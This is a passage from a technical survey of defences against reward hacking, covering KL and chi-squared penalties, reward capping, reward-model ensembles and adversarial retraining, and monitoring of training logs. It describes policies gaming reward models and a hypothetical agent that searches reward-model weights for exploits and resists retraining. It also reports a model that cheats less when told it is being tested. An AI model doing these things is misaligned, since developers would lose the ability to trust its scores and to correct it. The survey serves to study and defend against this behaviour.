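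Many of the results on heavy and light tails assume that error is independent of true value, which critics thought unrealistic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound without that assumption. It needs only the correlation ρ between the learned score and true value on the base policy's behaviour, which has to be positive. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average score and average true value, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

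ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz again. Once U and V are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the part of the score that true value does not explain is U − ρV. Its variance is 1 − ρ², so a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can gain at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) from it. Any further rise in the score has to come from true value.

If the correlation is 0.8, a policy has a chi-squared divergence of 4, and its average score rises by 1.5 standard deviations, then true value must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. The policy that exploited the Pareto tail raised its score by 17 standard deviations, but its chi-squared divergence was 100,000. At that divergence, the score would have to rise by more than 190 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement in true value.

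A developer can use this as a test after training. The test requires an estimate of the divergence, as well as true values for a sample of outputs from the base policy, which are used to estimate ρ and the standard deviations. A negative result means only that the score is not enough to rule out a fall in true value. All these estimates are unreliable if the tail is heavy enough for rare outputs to dominate them.

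The bound also suggests training the policy to maximise the average score minus λ · √χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the score. A better reward model therefore needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that this method still optimises against one fixed proxy and lacks strong guarantees for wider classes of correlated proxies. It proposes a policy that does well across the whole class.

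### Penalising the states a policy reaches

For an agent that takes many steps, a developer also has to decide what the divergence should compare. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the two policies would choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action. This distribution of visits is called the occupancy measure.

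Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient shows why it matters whether a penalty compares actions or states. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This barely increases a penalty on differences in actions, but it does increase one on differences in states. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a general lower bound on true reward.

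The two kinds of penalty are the same when an episode is a single chatbot answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Visits to states are harder to measure than probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to classify whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. Its output d estimates log w, and the training reward subtracts an amount proportional to e^d. They alternate between training the policy and training the discriminator. The estimate is likely to be weakest for the states that matter most, because the discriminator cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million state from a one-in-a-billion state if neither appears in the base policy's samples.

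They tested the method in four simulated environments besides the language-model test described below. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the unpenalised policy raised it by having autonomous cars block the on-ramps to a motorway. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of some restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, which made all its tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty strength for each method.

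| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from penalising states, and the choice of divergence made little difference. Using chi-squared instead of KL helped much more for the tomato robot. But the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

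The language-model test used a large reward model as the source of true value and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the 0.13 gap is weak evidence that chi-squared gives a higher peak. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and in most environments the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. The wider range matters because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do.

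Kwa and colleagues point out that their result for heavy tails still applies when the KL penalty compares visits to states. An agent whose reward errors are heavy-tailed therefore needs a penalty on state visits that uses a divergence other than KL.

### The same choice among samples

A developer who selects among samples also has to choose a penalty. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(U/λ), where U is the answer's score. This approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ. Inference-Time Pessimism instead uses weights that increase linearly with the score, which is the form a chi-squared penalty implies.

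Suppose a reward model gives 999 answers a score of 0.5 and one bad answer a score of 0.99. With λ = 0.05, soft best-of-N picks the bad answer 95% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary best-of-N. The exact chi-squared solution, with λ multiplying half the divergence, weights each answer by 1 + (its score − average score)/λ. It picks the bad answer about 1.1% of the time.

Hsu and colleagues use a simpler formula for the linear rule, with weights proportional to 1 + U/λ, which would pick the bad answer only 0.2% of the time. This formula is the exact solution for a stronger penalty, λ plus the average score. If scores average 0.5, the top answer can never have more than twice the average weight, however small λ is. They report that Inference-Time Pessimism stops improving early as N grows. If they ran it with this formula, the early stop is partly due to the formula rather than the chi-squared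 penalty.

Their own method, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two rules according to the scores it sees for each prompt. It first divides the scores by a fixed maximum so that they lie between 0 and 1, and then works as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them and sort the scores, r₁ being the highest.
2. Apply the Hill estimator to the distances from the maximum, using the top K = √N scores: κ = (1/K) · Σ ln((1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − rᵢ)).
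3. Set a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts.
4. Pick an answer at random with weights [1 + (a − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(a−1)).

As a approaches 1, the weights become exponential, the rule becomes soft best-of-N, and the Tsallis divergence behind this family becomes KL. At a = 2, the weights are linear and the divergence is chi-squared.

For example, if N is 16 and the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, then κ is 0.81. With κ₀ = 0.4, the order a is 1.67. At λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.95 gets 2.2 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. Soft best-of-N would give it 90 times the weight, and the linear formula would give it 1.75 times.

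Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on school mathematics, competition mathematics and college-level multiple-choice questions. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion, and increased N from 1 to 1,024. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved at first and then lost accuracy. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than Inference-Time Pessimism and did not lose accuracy afterwards. Its advantage varied with the pairing of language model and reward model. It beat every alternative for Mistral-7B with a Gemma reward model on competition mathematics, only matched best-of-N for a Llama pairing on the multiple-choice questions, and behaved like Inference-Time Pessimism for a Gemma pairing on school mathematics. Results were similar on open-ended instructions, where another reward model was used as a proxy for true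 value.

Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the fixed maximum, and light when few do. This is almost the reverse of the danger from tail exploits, which are rare and score far above everything else. In the example with 999 answers at 0.5 and one at 0.99, K is 31 and only one term of the sum is above zero, so κ is 0.13. A prompt whose top scores were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 would have a κ of about 1. With κ₀ = 0.5, the prompt with the isolated exploit gets a = 1.20 and the other gets a = 1.67, so Best-of-Tails favors high scores more strongly on the prompt with the exploit. The tail estimate therefore weakens the protection against the exploit, but Best-of-Tails still picks it only about 1.2% of the time, because even at a = 1.20 the weights grow much more slowly than an exponential.

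Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicts where a smaller N would help. A developer who has true values for a calibration set could choose the parameter a by measuring its effect directly, just as they could choose a cap on N.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy when N is below 50, and that scores can distort it when they form several clusters. At N = 64 it uses eight scores, so its standard error is about 35% of κ. Their formula for a is a heuristic, and κ₀ and K need validation. The method also needs a maximum score that no answer exceeds. Many reward models have no obvious maximum, and if an exploit scores above the assumed one, 1 − r is negative and the logarithm in step 2 is undefined.

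## Capping the reward, reshaping it, or distrusting high scores

Instead of strengthening the penalty, a developer can change the scores that the optimiser receives, most simply by capping them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed a cap as a possible defence against reward hacking because it can prevent strategies with a low probability of a very high reward. The paper also noted that a cap cannot prevent every kind of cheating. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes can close its eyes and earn exactly what it would earn in a clean office, so a cap low enough to discourage the trick would discourage cleaning too.

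An agent that acts over many steps may also need a cap on its total reward. With a limit of 1 point per step, it can still collect 1,000 points by exploiting a flaw 1,000 times.

### What a cap guarantees

Under a KL penalty, capping the reward B points above ordinary scores prevents the policy from drawing most of its outputs from any region with probability below about e^(−B/β) under the reference model. For B = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about one in 22,000. Raising the cap to 2 points lowers the limit to about one in 485 million, so when β is small, even a small change in the cap has a large effect on the limit.

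Keeping exploits below half of all outputs is a low standard. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, a region with a base probability of one in 220,000 can still make up 9% of outputs. Only regions rarer than about one in 22 million are sure to stay below 0.1%.

These figures assume the worst case, in which only the exploit reaches the cap. If ordinary outputs reach it too, there is a second guarantee. Let m be the cap and s the share of the base policy's outputs that score m or more. The optimal policy multiplies an output's probability by e^(min(U, m)/β)/Z, where Z is the base policy's average of e^(min(U, m)/β). Since Z is at least s · e^(m/β),

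largest probability ratio ≤ 1/s

A cap at the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores therefore stops any output from becoming more than 100 times as likely as before, however small β is. As β falls to zero, the optimal policy becomes a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%. A per-prompt cap lets reinforcement learning enforce a ratio limit indirectly, provided that training comes close to the optimal policy. As with a quantilizer, the capped reward does not favor the best output in the top 1% over the worst.

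### Limiting each score or only the average

Kwa and colleagues note that limiting each score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But limiting only the average score still allows rare exploits. If a policy's ordinary answers score 0 and one answer in 100,000 is an exploit that scores a million, the average score is 10. Applying the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to that average gives 0.99995 out of a possible 1, so the policy gets nearly the full reward from one answer in 100,000.

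If the developer applies the sigmoid to each score first, ordinary answers get 0.5 and the exploit gets 1, so the average is only 0.500005. To raise it to 0.9, the policy would have to give top-scoring answers 80% of the time.

A limit that moves with the policy's scores can fail as well. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average. The policy still hacked the reward, probably because the upper limit rose with its scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 points reduced the hacking.

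### Reshaping scores with a sigmoid

A hard cap treats all scores above it as equal. A smoother alternative makes each extra point worth less than the one before.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a function from the Bradley–Terry model. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Their target policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/β). The optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(u/β), so the two match when u is the logarithm of P(good):

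u = log sigmoid(U − U_ref)

If one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01, which seems closer to the difference in quality a person would notice.

The reference matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals. When they replaced these references with a constant zero, the log-sigmoid did worse than raw scores.

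They trained a small PaLM 2 language model at several KL penalty strengths. At every distance from the base policy, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than raw scores, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model. Raw scores had also encouraged the model to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional, and the log-sigmoid reduced both habits.

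The log-sigmoid also helps when a developer combines reward models for different qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformation favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. An answer can gain at most ln 2 (about 0.69) points by exceeding the reference on one quality, so an enormous score on that quality can no longer outweigh all the others.

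Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid without the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), rewards each answer with the reward model's estimated probability that it beats a reference answer, averaged over ten references by default. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, for one pass over about 33,000 examples. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting policy and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

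| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped around running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR (sigmoid) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The comparison evaluates each run after the same amount of training, not at its peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise peak performance. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. The training reward also levels off during this period, and the developer can use that as a signal to stop.

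Among other models, training on raw scores eventually collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen3-4B, where PAR made little difference. To check the automated judge used for these runs, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a Gemma2-2B run with PAR. One preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for the judge.

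The limit on PAR's reward does not fully explain why it works. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers led by about 26 points. If GPT-5's answer is the reference and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, this raw lead multiplies the odds of gibberish by e^263. The log-sigmoid reduces this factor to 1,024, and the sigmoid reduces it to 148. But Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, at which the sigmoid still allows a factor of e^100. The optimal policy could therefore consist mostly of exploits with base probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴³.

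The protection must come largely from how training proceeds. Five points above the reference, the sigmoid's slope is only about 1/38 of its slope at the reference, so training has much less incentive to push scores higher. Fu and colleagues also argue that bounded rewards make prediction easier for the critic, the network that estimates future reward during PPO. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The function's shape also matters. With one bounded function that rose slowly at first and then abruptly, reward hacking appeared later in training.

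### When the large rewards are real

A cap discards information, which is harmless only if the extreme scores were mostly error. The profits of Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent really can be extreme, so bounding its rewards removes its incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Suppose the developer clips each day's reward to between −5% and +5%. One strategy earns 1% every day. Another earns 1.05% on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 80% on the remaining day. The first has the higher true average, 1% against 0.97%. But clipping counts the 80% loss as only 5%, so the second appears to average 1.04% and the agent learns to prefer it.

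Capping only the gains would avoid this mistake and limit the effect of a glitch like the mispriced share, which would add only 0.000005 percentage points to the average return instead of 1. But the agent would ignore how far a real gain exceeds 5%, and some good investments earn most of their return from a few such gains.

### Using several reward models

A cap treats every high score alike. With several reward models, a developer can instead ask whether a high score has support from more than one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores: the average, the minimum, and

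average − λ · variance

Suppose five reward models agree about an output, except that one overrates it by r points. The average rises by r/5, with no limit as r grows, while the minimum does not change. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the average. With λ = 0.5, the error changes the combined score by 0.2r − 0.08r², which is never more than 0.125 points and is negative once r exceeds 2.5. If r is 40, the combined score falls by 120 points.

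If four of the five models share the error, the variance rule raises the exploit's score when r is below 10, by at most 2 points. The minimum still does not change. If all five share the error, the variance is zero and the exploit gains the full r points under every rule.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true value. In some runs they gave a quarter of the training examples wrong labels, to imitate disagreement between human judges. Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

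With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance substantially.

All five models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which affected the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Such models are likely to share any mistake that comes from the data or from the language model they are built on. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that some bad behaviours might affect all the reward functions in a combination. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

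Adding more models to an ensemble may not help if they share a flaw. If five models each have an independent 1% chance of overrating a bad output, all five will overrate the same one once in 10 billion times. But if they also share a flaw that affects one bad output in 10,000, all five will fail at about that rate, and adding a hundred more models with the same flaw would not lower it.

The members also need a common scale. If one model's scores are ten points lower than the others' on every answer, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, and the ensemble will offer almost no protection.

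Bukharin and colleagues later tested when disagreement is informative by training two reward models on labels from a gold model and comparing the models' disagreement with true quality. For ordinary samples, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. For outputs from a search for exploits, where the models disagreed much more, the correlation was −0.70. Subtracting disagreement from every score could therefore add noise to ordinary training. This suggests applying a penalty only when disagreement is unusually high, although Bukharin and colleagues instead used the finding to search for exploits.

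Another drawback is that several large reward models take more memory and computing power than one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both and that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained. Fu and colleagues also tested a single reward model made by averaging the weights of five. Its win rate in their main experiment was 60.7%, well above raw scores but below PAR.

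### Retraining on the exploits

An ensemble leaves each reward model's errors in place. Bukharin and colleagues try to remove them by finding exploits and adding them to the training data. Their method, Adv-RM, works in rounds:

1. Train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above the base policy's average and that a second reward model scores as low as possible.
2. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary samples.
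3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Training against the resulting reward models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The loss function helps to explain why so few examples can make a difference. The loss is almost the same whether the better answer leads by 5 points or 50, but it is large when the worse answer leads by a wide margin. If the reward model scores gibberish 26 points above a good answer, the error adds nothing to the loss until a training pair includes it. That pair then adds 26, about as much as 38 pairs on which the model gives equal scores.

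A deliberate search also finds many more exploits than ordinary training does, so a developer who collects only those that turn up in training will miss most of what a search could find. In tests with a gold model, Adv-RM fooled the target reward model on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained against the same reward model for three times the best number of steps fooled it on only 7.6%.

Exploits may remain even if the attack fails to find any. The search relies on a second reward model to recognise bad answers, so it will miss any flaw that both models share. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is also limited to text that a language model would naturally write. Their own search, which produced the gibberish, did not have this limit or need a second model. The method could also teach the reward model a new error, because no person checks the labels, and an unusual answer that only the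 target model rated correctly would count as an exploit.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Listing every possible exploit is hopeless, but a developer may be able to recognise outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower an output's score if it looks unfamiliar. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. On an unusual answer, the predictor tends to make larger errors. The corrected score is

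U − λ · (prediction error)²

and best-of-N picks the answer with the highest corrected score. Ideally, the typical answers would come from the reward model's own training data. Yu and colleagues used answers from the base policy as a substitute. Inference-Time Pessimism limits how far selection can shift probability away from the base policy, whereas this method, which they call caution, corrects each answer's score separately.

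The experiments on caution used Llama 3.2 3B and an OpenAssistant reward model, with N increased to 512. The predictor was trained only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well it works on new kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
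| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the losses at large N. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty could limit the damage from a bad reward model, but on those tests a developer who had true values for some answers would have done better to stop using it.

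Some of the gain may come from formatting. On one problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the required format, and caution moved it down to 996th. On another, the answer ranked first with caution was short, correct, and in the required format, and the reward model had ranked it 976th. Familiarity and correctness went together in both cases, but a correct solution that the base policy finds once in ten million attempts may look as unfamiliar as an exploit.

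Predictors that reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately gave worse results, apparently because they also reproduced unusual activations well. Predicting the outputs of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty, worked much worse than predicting the activations.

Yu and colleagues tested caution only for choosing among samples. Reinforcement learning would optimise against the corrected score, and could find outputs that resemble the predictor's training data but still receive undeserved scores. Subtracting the penalty also fails if the score rises faster than the penalty, so a developer might want to cap the score as well.

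### Agents that prepare for the worst

In a more general, theoretical form of distrust, an agent plans for the possibility that something new will turn out badly. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. At each step it considers only its most probable models, enough to cover a chosen share ρ of its belief, such as 95%. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Such an agent would hardly explore, so it can also let a trusted mentor choose an action when the mentor seems likely to earn much more, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

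Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe:

P(the agent is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − ρ) / (c · w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model that is identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the second model's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the first's. If ρ is high enough, the agent considers the second model when it works out the worst case, so any plan that causes E looks worthless, even if nobody has told the agent what E is or that it is bad.

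The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, ρ must be at least 0.99999999999 to keep the probability below 1%. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program can detect E within certain limits on time and memory. The mentor can still cause E. The agent takes too much computation to run unless the set of models is very simple.

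Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve a similar effect with a simpler agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, the value of its best plan is at most

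1 − (L + 1) · p

When that value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to trigger this. The safeguard has the structure of Pascal's mugging, since a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else and makes the agent hand over control.

The agent's prior leads it to associate novelty with loss. The prior covers every world that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on worlds that have shorter programs. In some of these worlds, all rewards become −L as soon as a certain simple event first occurs. Past experience cannot rule out such a world if the event has never happened. An unprecedented event with a short description therefore makes disaster seem more likely.

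The safety guarantee is that the agent's optimising policy will never cause an event E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can detect E, and C is a constant that does not depend on E. Unlike the 2020 result, this guarantee does not weaken when the true world is complex. But for an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L has to be at least about 10³⁰, even if C is zero.

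The performance guarantee compares the agent with its best mentor. Mentors also take control at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. In the long run, the agent does nearly as well as the best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The full bound on the total squared shortfall includes a term of 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3), but that total can never exceed T. Even with L = 1,999, the bound is therefore uninformative until T passes 10²², and the larger values of L that safety requires raise this threshold much further. The agent might perform well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

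Both guarantees assume that the true world is one the agent considers possible and that its true rewards are never negative. Safety also depends on the mentors, because the agent may repeat a catastrophe that a mentor causes first. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether an approximation could be both safe and useful. They point out that the agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be kept from achievements that are beyond its mentors. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

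## Checking whether training has found an exploit

Penalties, caps and distrust of high scores make reinforcement learning less likely to settle on a tail exploit, but they cannot rule it out. A developer therefore also has to monitor the training run, and to know which exploits training could find and which of those would show up in the logs.

### How training could reach a rare exploit

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces only what it samples. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. In a run of ten million rollouts (complete outputs or episodes the policy produces during training), the chance of sampling it is about one in 100 billion. A policy full of such exploits may maximize the learned reward, but training will not reach it directly from the base policy.

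Training could still reach the exploit in steps. Suppose the exploit combines six unusual features, each of which appears independently in one output in 1,000. A few thousand rollouts are enough to sample each feature, and if each one raises the score by itself, training can make them common one at a time. Training can't build up the exploit this way if only the full combination raises the score. When Kwa and colleagues rewarded a model for writing "the", the change could be gradual because its texts scored higher as they used the word more, from a little too often to almost exclusively. The gibberish that fooled the Skywork reward model looks harder to reach because it scored below GPT-5's answers until it was very long. A policy that already wrote good answers would have lost reward on the way.

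After training first samples an exploit, many more rollouts pass before the exploit takes over. Suppose its probability starts at one in a million per rollout and doubles each time it appears. The first appearance takes about a million rollouts, the second another 500,000, and so on, for a total of about two million. The developer therefore has about a million rollouts after the first appearance to notice the exploit. If each appearance instead multiplies the probability by ten, the developer has only about 110,000.

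The training algorithm also affects how much an extreme score matters. RLOO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average of the other answers to the same prompt. If seven answers score zero and one scores r, the high scorer gets an advantage of r. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the group, so the high scorer's advantage in that update is √7, or about 2.6, however large r is. The drawback is that a tiny undeserved lead has as much influence as a huge one.

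A model that plans could carry out an exploit it had never tried in training, without approaching it gradually. An agent that aims for a high output from the reward model and can predict the effects of its actions might get access to the reward model's weights, use gradient descent to search for situations with extreme scores, and work out how to bring one about. Retraining the reward model on exploits after they appear would come too late if the first one was catastrophic. The agent would also have a reason to prevent the retraining, because it would lower the agent's score as judged by the current reward model.

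This argument assumes, among other things, that the agent aims for the reward itself, which training on a reward does not guarantee, and that it can predict scores for situations it has never seen. A detector for unfamiliar situations might help, since recognising that a situation is new is easier than judging its worth, but the agent would have a reason to fool the detector too.

### Would an exploit stand out in the logs?

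Kwa and colleagues wrote in a 2024 Alignment Forum post on their result for KL penalties that it could be impossible to distinguish a policy with rare exploits from the base policy by its behavior. A reader objected that training has to sample the exploits in order to learn them, and that if their rewards are large enough to change the policy despite being so rare, they should be trivial to catch as outliers. The reader allowed one exception, a model that worked out the reward function and carried out the exploit without practice, but called this a much more specific and speculative story.

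Kwa and colleagues accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They were still concerned about future training methods, which might generalise better to situations that never come up in training, or might be too opaque for anyone to inspect the rewards, for example if an agent learned from situations it simulated internally. They had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

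Sorting the log by score will reveal an exploit that scores a million, but under a KL penalty an exploit can dominate the policy's outputs with a much less extreme score. Suppose ordinary scores under the base policy are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an exploit has a probability of one in 100,000 under that policy. The table shows the score at which the exploit makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs, and the average score of the policy's other outputs.

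| β | Score the exploit needs | Average score of other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |

With a strong penalty, an exploit has to score far above all other answers for training to find it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, it can score slightly less than the trained policy's average answer. It would not have stood out at the start of training either, because the best of 100,000 ordinary answers would score about 4.4. Outlier detection therefore works best when the penalty is strong, and may fail when the penalty is weak, which is when the developer needs it more.

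Reading a random sample of outputs does not solve the problem. A behaviour with a frequency of one in 100,000 appears in 10,000 rollouts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A developer needs about 300,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts. If 10,000 rollouts contain no exploit, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that exploits occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day could send out up to about 300 exploits.

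### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so a developer can measure how close it is to a behaviour that it has never shown. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in large deployments from small tests. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's output will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific text, one pass through the model is enough.
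2. Convert p to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest ψ and fit a straight line, ln P(ψᵢ > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the riskiest query expected among n queries, where ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If p is the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour, the theory implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest in 1,000. Ignoring its sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the method predicts an exponent of 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400.

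Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

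During training, a developer could use the first step alone to calculate a known exploit's probability at each checkpoint. The developer could then see the probability rise, for example from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, before any rollout contains the exploit. The full forecast is less suitable because it extrapolates from few queries to many for a fixed model, and training keeps changing the model. The method also cannot find an exploit that nobody has thought to look for.

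Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and a model that recognises tests can break this assumption. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low rate of shortcuts in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

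### Near-empty answers that earned full marks

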